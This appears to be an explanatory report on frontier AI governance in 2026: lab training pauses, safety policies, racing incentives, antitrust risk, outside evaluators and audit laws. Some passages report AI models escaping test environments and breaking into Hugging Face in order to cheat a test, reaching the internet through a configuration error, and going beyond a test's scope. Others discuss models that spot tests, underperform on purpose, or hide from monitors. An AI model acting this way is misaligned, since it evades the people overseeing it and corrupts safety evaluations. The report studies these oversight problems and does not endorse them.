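OpenAI also paused training several times after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. Most of these pauses affected reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and an algorithm strengthens the behaviour that scores well. The model often has software tools at this stage, so it can do damage before training ends.

| Period in 2026 | What OpenAI paused | What continued or soon resumed |
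|---|---|---|
| From July | Use of frontier models in its research clusters where they could run code or had tools that could reach the internet | Some work, under tighter controls |
| Two weeks in the summer | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Some research, with smaller-scale work afterwards |
| Until 28 August | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Smaller training runs and tests |
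| From 7 August | Astra work below the new security standard | Astra work that met the standard |
| About 20 September to 1 October | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models | Probably customers' use, since OpenAI spoke only of internal use |

Anthropic also paused only part of its work. It reported on 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

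The summer pauses caused great cost and delay, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The company used the time to separate risky work from the internet and to extend its monitoring, which had not previously covered all training with tools. Monitoring now uses about a fifth as much computing power as running the monitored models. If the system detects a likely violation of an important security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. This rule lets people who can act quickly stop the work without waiting for the chief executive.

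Despite these measures, there was another escape in September, when a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI paused again and, before restarting, had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, some of which let them reach the live internet, according to the company's statement in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI fixed the flaws and reported finding no easy way for agents to reach the internet while hiding from the monitors.

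OpenAI itself decided when it was safe to resume training frontier AI, and told the public on 23 October, three weeks after training had resumed. The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) that two outside groups had separately found weaknesses in the company's internal systems earlier in the year but had not verified the repairs.

### Anthropic's dropped pledge

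The pauses show that developers can stop some of their work when they want to. The first version of Anthropic's policy, as GovAI describes it, required the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Anthropic removed this pledge when it rewrote the policy on 24 February 2026.

Anthropic's main reason is that the total risk depends on every developer. If one company stopped while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the company that stopped could no longer do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

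The company also found it hard to write precise rules for future models. Two weeks before the rewrite, it concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automated AI research. But Anthropic (2026) added that ruling this out with confidence was getting harder, and that the assessments were more subjective than it would like. The new policy has fewer fixed requirements and relies more on published arguments. It also includes a public roadmap of safety goals, which Anthropic says are not hard commitments.

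Anthropic now commits to delay a model in two situations, both involving AI that has crossed the threshold for automated research. In the first, Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It would then wait until it could make a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained, or until it no longer believed it had a significant lead. In the second, it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have good safety measures. It would then wait until its own were at least as good. It can also pause in other circumstances.

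The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that the rewrite broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. Someone might have joined Anthropic, for example, because it had promised to stop. He also called flexibility the new policy's fundamental design principle. Flexibility helps when a rule turns out to be badly designed, but it makes it hard for outsiders to show that a company has broken its word.

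The new commitments may rarely apply. Companies hide their progress from one another, and Anthropic concedes that it will often be unable to tell whether it is in either situation. Neither commitment would require Anthropic to wait in a close race with a careless rival, although that may be when the danger is greatest.

The best defence of the rewrite is that a limited promise a company will keep is worth more than a broad one it would abandon under pressure. Anthropic's pause in August supports this a little, since the company had already dropped the pledge. But the pause lasted weeks and covered only part of its work, so it is weak evidence of whether Anthropic would stop for a year while a competitor overtook it.

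OpenAI also allows itself to relax its safeguards if a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. It must first judge that doing so wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. That last condition requires little if the rival's safeguards are very weak.

### Boards, trusts and foundations

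Directors of an ordinary company usually answer to shareholders, who may lose money if a product is late. Anthropic and OpenAI have unusual structures that are meant to give safety more weight.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust gained new powers in April 2026. It can request an external review of a Risk Report, and it must approve the reviewers. The Trust and the board must both approve any report in which Anthropic justifies going ahead largely on the grounds that others pose similar or greater risks. In other cases, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide and then inform the Trust. The Trust could respond by appointing different directors, but this would be too slow to stop a release planned for the following week.

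A non-profit foundation has controlled OpenAI's business since a restructuring in October 2025, and the board's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release. Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee, told the Associated Press that year that it could request delays, but declined to say whether it had ever halted a release. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, an ordinary listed company, and has no comparable trust or foundation above it.

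A board can also be unable to use its legal powers in practice. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Almost all employees threatened to leave, investors pressed for his return, and he was back within five days. Most of the directors who had removed him then left the board. Directors who wanted to block a model's release would face similar pressure if staff and investors disagreed with them, although the 2023 dispute wasn't publicly about a particular model.

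There is no public evidence that a board, trust or foundation has stopped the release of a frontier model against the chief executive's wishes. OpenAI's posts about Astra and the summer pauses don't identify who made the decisions, so the committee may have insisted on some of them in private. The possibility of a veto may also make executives more careful, which would leave no public trace. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose public summaries of decisions, which would make it possible to find out.

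## Why developers struggle to slow down alone, and how they try to coordinate

Even a board that firmly controls its company would hesitate to slow down for a year while its competitors carried on. In July 2026, senior staff at several leading AI companies signed a statement acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development, as Huamani reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). They asked the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned in September. According to the progressive news site Common Dreams, he said even developers worried about the technology are afraid to slow down, because another company or country could overtake them.

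### A game between two companies

A simple game shows why companies that fear a catastrophe might still race towards one. The numbers are illustrative, not estimates of real risk.

Two companies compete for a prize worth 100. Each can race, or pace its work to leave time for safety. In a catastrophe, each company would lose 100 and neither would win the prize.

- If both pace, the chance of catastrophe is 2%, and each company is equally likely to win.
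- If only one races, the chance is 6%, and the racer wins 80% of the time.
- If both race, the chance is 10%, and each is again equally likely to win.

A company's average payoff is (1 − p) × share × 100 − p × 100, where p is the chance of catastrophe and share is the company's chance of winning if there is no catastrophe. When both companies pace, each gets 0.98 × 0.5 × 100 − 0.02 × 100 = 47. A company that races alone gets 0.94 × 0.8 × 100 − 0.06 × 100 = 69.2.

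| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A paces** | A gets 47, B gets 47 | A gets 12.8, B gets 69.2 |
| **A races** | A gets 69.2, B gets 12.8 | A gets 35, B gets 35 |

If A expects B to pace, A gets 47 by pacing or 69.2 by racing. If A expects B to race, A gets 12.8 by pacing or 35 by racing. Racing is better by 22.2 in both cases, so A races. B faces the same choice and races too. Each ends up with 35 when they would have had 47 if both had paced, and a catastrophe is five times as likely. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and it can arise even when both companies understand the danger.

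If the penalty for racing averages more than 22.2, pacing becomes the better choice whatever the other company does. Better monitoring reduces the fine needed, because a racer pays only if it is caught. With a 50% chance of detection, the fine has to be above 44.4. With a 10% chance, it has to be above 222, which is more than twice the prize and perhaps more than the company could pay.

Fear of a catastrophe could also make a company pace, but only if it were very strong. If the other numbers stay the same, each company would have to lose more than 655 in a catastrophe before pacing became the better choice. A company can't lose more than it owns, though its executives might fear for their own lives. The payoffs also exclude harm to everyone else, so a disaster that killed a million other people would count no more than one that only bankrupted the two companies.

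The model leaves out a lot. There are more than two frontier developers, some of them in China, and they disagree about the risk. They also make this choice repeatedly, so a company that could see its rival racing could threaten to race in return, which might keep both pacing. Slowing down can also be partial, like the pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in the summer of 2026, which set them back much less than losing the race would have. And the model gives no value to the benefits of faster progress, such as earlier medical treatments.

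### The Frontier Model Forum

Developers find it easier to cooperate on safety work that doesn't require anyone to slow down. In 2023, shortly after making voluntary commitments at the White House, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum. The law firm Akin Gump's *White House Partners with Industry on AI Commitments* lists the forum's aims, which include advancing safety research, drawing up best practices for frontier models, and sharing information with lawmakers, other companies, academics and civil society.

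If one member finds a way to stop users from splitting a forbidden request into harmless-looking steps, for example, the others can copy it without falling behind. But none of those aims limits speed. If shared research halved every risk in the game, both companies would still race, though the chance of catastrophe would fall from 10% to 5%. The advantage of racing would rise from 22.2 to 26.1, because the companies would have less to fear.

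### Amodei's essay and the replies

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive made a more ambitious proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), calling on developers to slow the rate at which they improve their models' capabilities. By pacing, he means that companies keep training models but take enough time to make them safe, and that outside evaluators confirm they have done so.

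Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind. One is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do a growing share of the work of building better AI. He believes this has made progress drastically faster since about the summer. The other is the Hugging Face breach. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could use a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) to take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That is a personal forecast, but similar, less severe incidents had already happened at other companies, including his own.

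He also said he hadn't supported a slowdown in 2023 because models then couldn't act coherently as agents or deceive people in significant ways, so researchers could have learned little from them about how to control more powerful systems. He thinks today's models are worth studying, and that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he would use the time for more testing, more careful operations and research into what happens inside models.

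His plan has three steps:

- **Embedded evaluators.** Outside experts would work inside each developer with access like an employee's. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for anyone else.
- **Coordination among democracies.** Developers in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
- **Global coordination.** Democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

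In the game, evaluators would raise the chance of catching a racer, and coordination among democracies would create a rule against racing, but neither would add a penalty. Amodei wants governments to require evaluators, but he also wants companies to start setting standards together now, because laws take time.

Three rivals replied publicly the same day. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed on the need to pace development and promised to bring in evaluators too. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wrote that the essay "points to the right path forward". Elon Musk of SpaceXAI (also called xAI) posted "Dario is right". But Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman nor Musk fully endorsed the plan, and Common Dreams reports that other chief executives were less supportive afterwards.

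Musk's support was also narrower than it first appeared. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he said research was unlikely to slow, although companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would protect people from misuse of a released model, but it would not have prevented the Hugging Face breach, which happened during testing. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026), Jensen Huang of Nvidia said that companies must pause unsafe products until they know how to control them. A company can pause alone, but in the game that choice leaves it with 12.8.

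Amodei thinks competition can also favour safety, and calls this a "race to the top". *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), a follow-up published in November, gives hiring as an example. When people join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He reports that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. In the game, such a reward would raise the payoff for pacing, but it would have to be worth more than 22.2 to change the result. A practice that attracts recruits may also require a much smaller sacrifice than a year's delay.

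Amodei admits that when Anthropic is ahead, it sets a more powerful example but also speeds up the whole field. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi objects that Anthropic therefore draws its rivals into a race to build superintelligence as well as a race to improve safety. He considers this a bad trade because he thinks even the best current safety practices are far from adequate. By November, Amodei was no longer relying on example alone. He proposed legislation with speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

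### The White House Accord

President Donald Trump rejected the calls for regulation in mid-September, but on 29 September he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Altman, Amodei, Musk, Huang, Sundar Pichai of Google and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta. Its commitments cover internal controls, an external auditor, a board committee and meetings between the companies. Amodei saw the Accord as support for steps similar to his embedded evaluators.

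The Accord brought in Meta and Nvidia, neither of which had publicly agreed with Amodei on 12 September. But it is voluntary, and Trump has encouraged "self-policing", according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). None of the four commitments limits how fast a company can develop AI. If an auditor found that a company had neglected its safety work, the company would face no fine under the Accord. It might still lose customers or staff if the finding became public, but the expected loss would have to be large to outweigh the advantage of winning the race.

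### Why an agreement to slow down may be illegal

The two companies in the game could solve their problem by signing a contract in which each promises to pace and to pay a large sum if it races. That contract might be illegal in the United States, where the main antitrust law, the Sherman Act, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. If rivals agree to hold back better products, customers may get less for their money, much as they would if the rivals agreed to raise prices. Each company can still lawfully decide on its own to slow down.

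An agreement between competitors can break antitrust law even if its purpose is safety. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional body had banned its members from competing on price because it said cheap engineering could endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this defence because it amounted to saying that competition itself was unreasonable. Developers would have a stronger case for agreeing on how to test models, which could help customers compare products, than for agreeing to limit how quickly those products improve.

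On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in northern California. They want to represent paying subscribers across the country. Huamani reports their claim that the companies agreed, mostly through the essay and the public replies to it, to slow down, and that this would make subscriptions less valuable. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* quotes their argument that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous".

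The subscribers don't object to companies slowing down individually, or asking for regulation or an antitrust exemption. They also take the danger seriously. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, said AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between powerful companies control its safety.

The subscribers may struggle to prove that the companies made an agreement. Altman promised evaluators, but he didn't commit to a particular speed in his reply to the essay, and Musk expected research to continue at the same pace. A court could decide that the executives had expressed similar opinions without committing to a slowdown. The subscribers would have a stronger case if the companies had agreed on dates, limits and penalties. Those details would also make a slowdown more likely to work, so developers take on more legal risk as they make their promises more useful.

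The court has not decided these questions. SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the other companies and take its dispute to arbitration, a private alternative to court. The subscribers opposed this on 27 October (Koenig, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*, 2026). In the latest reported step, the judge refused to let SpaceXAI separate itself, but didn't settle whether the companies broke the law (Mathur-Ashton, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*, 16 November 2026).

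### Do the Accord's meetings count as a waiver?

Amodei anticipated the legal problem in his September essay, where he asked the government to mediate talks between developers or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption or a new law before starting work. They could both be right, because a company doesn't need an exemption to invite evaluators into its own offices, but it might need one to agree with a rival to limit how fast they develop AI.

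The Accord's meetings probably don't amount to the waiver Amodei wanted. A president can bring competitors together, but exemptions from federal antitrust law generally have to come from Congress. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940), oil companies had bought up surplus petrol to support its price. The Supreme Court said the companies would not have gained immunity even if government employees had known about the scheme and quietly approved it.

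The Accord could still make a federal prosecution less likely, since an administration that encouraged the meetings would find it awkward to punish companies for attending. But the next administration could take a different view, and customers can sue without the government's permission and recover three times their losses if they win. The subscribers' case was still going seven weeks after the signing. Companies could use the meetings fairly safely to warn one another about a new kind of attack or to compare testing methods. Discussing when to release their next models or how large to make their next training runs would be much riskier.

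Congress doesn't seem close to passing an antitrust exemption. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, said at a hearing that "there is no world" in which he would agree to one for companies this powerful. In early December, AP listed the leading proposals in Congress as federal safety standards, continuous independent evaluation, mandatory incident reports and transparency rules. The list didn't include an antitrust exemption. A law that limited the pace of development equally for every developer would largely avoid the antitrust problem, because the companies would be following a rule instead of making an agreement with each other.

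### Would a slowdown protect the leading companies?

Hawley worried that the companies could collude and stifle competition. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous, but asks why Amodei should help set its speed. He points out that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, so a slowdown could preserve its lead at a convenient time. Alberto's commentary, *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, takes Amodei's worries at face value but mentions that some people read the essay as marketing for the share sale.

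The companies could gain from a slowdown even if it did nothing for safety. In the game, they benefit from pacing together only because it makes a catastrophe less likely, since the prize is fixed and racing costs nothing extra. Real developers, however, spend enormous sums on computers and staff to keep up with each other. If they all agreed to compete less, they could save much of that money and still charge customers the same price. Amodei presents it as a benefit of coordinated pacing that developers would have time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

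His defenders can reply that leading companies won't accept a slowdown that ruins them, so a workable plan has to partly protect their business. A self-interested motive also doesn't make the danger less real. And a slowdown can be designed to favour newcomers. A limit on only the largest training runs, for example, would hold back Anthropic and OpenAI while a smaller company caught up. Requiring every developer to pay for the same expensive audits would instead favour the leaders, who could afford them most easily.

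This reply is convincing when a government sets the limits and outsiders check that companies follow them. It is much weaker when the leading developers set the limits themselves, because they could choose the audits over the cap on training runs, and could describe either as a safety measure.

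## Outside testing and audits

Rules that limit AI developers are much more useful if outsiders can check whether companies follow them. Outsiders help by testing what models can do, checking how companies manage risk, and publicly grading companies. People often use the word "audit" for all three.

### Testing, checking and grading

Testers check, for example, whether the virology model could correct a faulty laboratory procedure. OpenAI distinguishes between tests of what a model can do, tests of its safeguards, and comparisons between models.

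People who check a company's practices might ask whether staff ran the tests they promised, whether the results support the safety case, and whether a manager ignored a warning. An audit in the strict sense compares what a developer does with what its framework or the law requires. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes confirming a developer's own assessment from repeating the work with independent methods. Confirming is usually quicker, but a reviewer who relies on the developer's method can overlook problems that method doesn't detect.

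Outside groups can grade AI companies without inside access. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns against building superintelligence, publishes the best-known scorecard, the AI Safety Index. It draws on public documents and a questionnaire that it sends to companies. In its answers, OpenAI named the British and American government institutes and three private testing organisations as outside testers. In the December 2025 index, which predates the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic and OpenAI got the highest overall grade, a C+. Google DeepMind got a C, and five other companies got a D or a D-minus.

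A scorecard can grade a company that gives outsiders no access, but the grade partly reflects how much the company discloses. A secretive developer with strong safeguards could get a worse grade than one that publishes an excellent framework its staff ignore.

| Job | Who does it | Access needed | Result | Who can act on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing a model | Government institutes, non-profits and specialist companies | The model, ideally before release and with some safeguards off | Scores and descriptions of failures | The developer, which can fix or withhold the model |
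| Checking a company | Non-profits and consultancies | Internal documents, data and staff | A report, often with redactions | Executives and boards, and regulators where a law applies |
| Grading companies | Campaign and research groups | Public documents and answers to questions | Letter grades | Customers, investors, job applicants and voters |

### Government institutes and non-profits

Britain set up an AI taskforce in April 2023 with an initial £100 million, turned it into the AI Safety Institute that November, and later renamed it the AI Security Institute. The United States founded its own AI Safety Institute in the same month, but gave it only $10 million in March 2024. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, then the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence in October 2026. In 2025 the commerce secretary,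 Howard Lutnick, said the center would "evaluate and enhance US innovation". An agency that has to promote an industry may be reluctant to publish bad news about it.

Both governments set up their institutes to work with companies that volunteer their models, while the European Union's AI Office can demand information from developers and fine them. In April 2024 Politico reported that many companies had not given the institutes their most advanced models before release. OpenAI's answers to the questionnaire suggest that cooperation later improved.

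On 25 July 2026, the British institute began a routine cyber evaluation on closed networks that imitate real ones. In some cases, models from OpenAI and another developer went beyond the scope of the test. OpenAI later disclosed that the institute had informed it on 3 August. The institute could not retrain the model itself and had to leave that to OpenAI.

The most prominent non-profit tester is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), in Berkeley, California. In 2026 it tested GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 before their release. METR staff also spent three weeks each at Anthropic and OpenAI attacking the systems that monitor the companies' own AI agents, and found new weaknesses at both. A colleague from the non-profit Redwood Research joined the work at OpenAI.

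Another non-profit, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, wants audits to be compulsory for all frontier developers. Nat Purser, its director of US policy, told AP that more powerful models are harder to oversee.

### An assessment of Anthropic, from start to finish

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work on new models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on the assessment at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 people and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. They mainly analysed Anthropic's records, so the result doesn't come from a set number of test runs.

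The main measure was an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. Since October 2025, the index had risen an estimated 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). At that rate, Anthropic made as much progress in one year as it previously had in nearly two.

Other ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR got 1.4 when it included models from every developer. It suggested that this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the speed-up, or because the company tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks, but said it wouldn't be surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3.

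METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Anthropic employees who used its most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Those figures came from informal polls and interviews. If the company was improving its models only about twice as fast, such estimates are a poor guide to its overall speed.

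Doubling the speed of AI progress is one way to cross Anthropic's threshold for automated research. In August the company told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this statement with the private version of the report, which METR had read and in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also called it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private report.

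In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. People who had read only the public version couldn't have known how close the decision was.

The public still can't check most of METR's reasoning, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could disclose the redactions and describe in general terms what was missing. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He said that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. This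 concern is reasonable, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement.

### Evaluators inside the companies

METR's assessment began before Amodei promised embedded evaluators on 12 September, and Anthropic treats the assessment as separate from that promise. The company first named the consultancy Accenture as an embedded evaluator. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access.

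Six METR employees now have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, they can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR can criticise publicly without revealing the redacted material.

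Other evaluators have fewer rights. Anthropic is developing three tiers of evaluators. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in this tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.

Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs doubts that six people can audit a frontier developer. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he points out that large banks have teams of resident examiners and decades of established procedure. Six people can still find a serious problem, as smaller METR teams already have. But if they find nothing, there may still be a problem in material they had no time to read.

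Sam Altman had promised that OpenAI would give evaluators similar access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four organisations. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe some of the terms, and thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* goes through all four organisations. Much of the organisations' work concerns alignment, meaning whether a model pursues the goals its developers intend.

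| Evaluator | What it will examine | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine safety controls, and whether anyone could detect it | Six people for four months. To publish what employees tell them, they need OpenAI's confirmation or independent evidence |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than the survey METR had proposed |
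| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December, with nothing published about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers |

These are useful projects, but they don't match Altman's promise. Transluce describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said that none of the four evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no agreed standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

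thezvi also notes that none of the four will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. The company has therefore let outsiders in mainly to study its models and tests, although its decisions during the Astra launch are where a check on its conduct would have been most useful.

### Audit laws in Illinois and California

Illinois is the first American state to require independent audits of frontier developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, in early July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) notes that he did so despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state AI laws.

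The law covers developers that use more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model, including later modifications, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Only those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year must hire an auditor. Most of the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audit requirement starts a year later. This gives specialists about a year and a half from the bill's passage to develop the expertise to do the audits, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

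Every year, the auditor must assess whether the developer follows its own framework, whether its internal controls work, and whether there are material gaps. MS Law Group adds that the public gets a summary and regulators get a redacted copy. The framework must cover subjects such as cybersecurity and the internal use of models, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). But the developer writes the framework, so a company with weak rules could pass an audit by following them.

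The penalties are small. Latham & Watkins (2026) report that only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, and that penalties are capped at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, $1 million is 0.2% of that revenue, and the share is far smaller for the largest developers. A critical summary might cost a company more if it put off customers or investors.

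California's SB 813, which became law on 9 September 2026, created a system that is voluntary for developers (LegiScan, *CA SB813*, 2026). From January, the state's Government Operations Agency will oversee a framework for independent verification organisations, which will assess AI systems and models. Senator McNerney's office describes requirements for their expertise and methods. Careless companies have little reason to use these organisations, though a careful one might do so to reassure its customers.

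California's AB 1405, as introduced in 2025, proposed that AI auditors enrol with the state and that people be able to report auditors' misconduct. This would make it easier to spot an auditor with a record of protecting its clients.

### Who pays, who publishes and who can end the access

Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, and in August 2026 it reported about $71 million in new funding commitments. METR discloses that developers give it access to their models and let it use them for free. Transluce isn't accepting payment from OpenAI either, though OpenAI covers the computing costs.

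Accenture's position is more awkward because Anthropic funds its evaluation directly and the two companies already run a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* mentions an open letter in which a group of evaluators argued against other significant business ties of this kind. Accenture is large enough to survive without Anthropic's money, but it would still have a partnership to lose. Goodfire also has a complicated relationship with OpenAI, the company it is evaluating. According to thezvi, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had declined.

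Auditors can depend on developers for income even when audits are compulsory. Developers in Illinois will hire their own auditors, and an auditor who wants next year's contract has a reason to be lenient. Donations can support a few non-profits, but probably not a yearly audit of every large developer.

Developers also influence what evaluators can publish. Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over publication because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Transluce keeps editorial control of its report, but OpenAI can request redactions and decides whether to grant any extra access. Transluce will publish its requests and OpenAI's answers. It will also give its complete findings to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which has the power to halt a release, so the committee will see the strongest evidence even if the public does not.

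If an evaluator is too critical, a developer may not invite it back. Anthropic's response to one critical review is encouraging. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its claim that the risk from automated research was very low, and a few months later Anthropic gave METR far greater access. But Anthropic would have looked bad if it had excluded the best-known evaluator after a critical review. A smaller evaluator has less of this protection, and under a voluntary arrangement it has no legal right to return.

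Greater access also makes evaluators more attractive to thieves. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key to its accounts for public AI models in March and probed its systems in May. It believes they got no sensitive information. An evaluator with access to unreleased models needs security nearly as strong as a developer's, which is expensive for a small non-profit.

### Models that recognise a test

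Models can recognise when they are being tested, even by independent evaluators with good access, and Apollo Research and OpenAI have shown that this awareness affects models' behaviour. A model might even do badly on purpose to hide a dangerous ability.

When METR tested GPT-5 in 2025, it used AI to review the model's written reasoning for signs that the model was underperforming on purpose. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the review helped it conclude that this was unlikely. The review also caught many cases of cheating. OpenAI answered a checklist of questions, which made METR more confident that the results weren't misleading. These checks work only if the developer is honest and the model's written reasoning reflects how it reaches its answers.

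Embedded evaluators can also study a model's ordinary work, when it is less likely to treat the situation as a test. Apollo Research will look for attempts by models to undermine safety controls during internal use at OpenAI, and Transluce will read transcripts from earlier training and evaluation runs. A tester who gets a finished model for a week before release would struggle to do either.

But better access doesn't give evaluators a reliable way to measure the risk. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for finding out whether powerful AI systems might try to escape human control. Good results on alignment benchmarks may only mean that the model learned to do well on those benchmarks. She also points out that companies rarely make safety claims precise enough for an outsider to verify. An auditor can check whether a developer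 ran the tests it promised, but can't yet certify that a model that passes them will stay under control.

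## Incident reports, whistleblowers and employees who speak out

Outside evaluators need the developer to give them access, but people can also learn of a danger in other ways. A developer may disclose it, voluntarily or because a law requires it. A victim may notice the damage and go public. An employee may tell the authorities, or resign and speak publicly. Most of these happened in 2026, and the best-documented cases involved OpenAI.

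### The Hugging Face breach

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and data. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. Some safeguards were off, and the models had no direct access to the internet. The models found a way out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, where they expected to find material that would help them cheat on the test.

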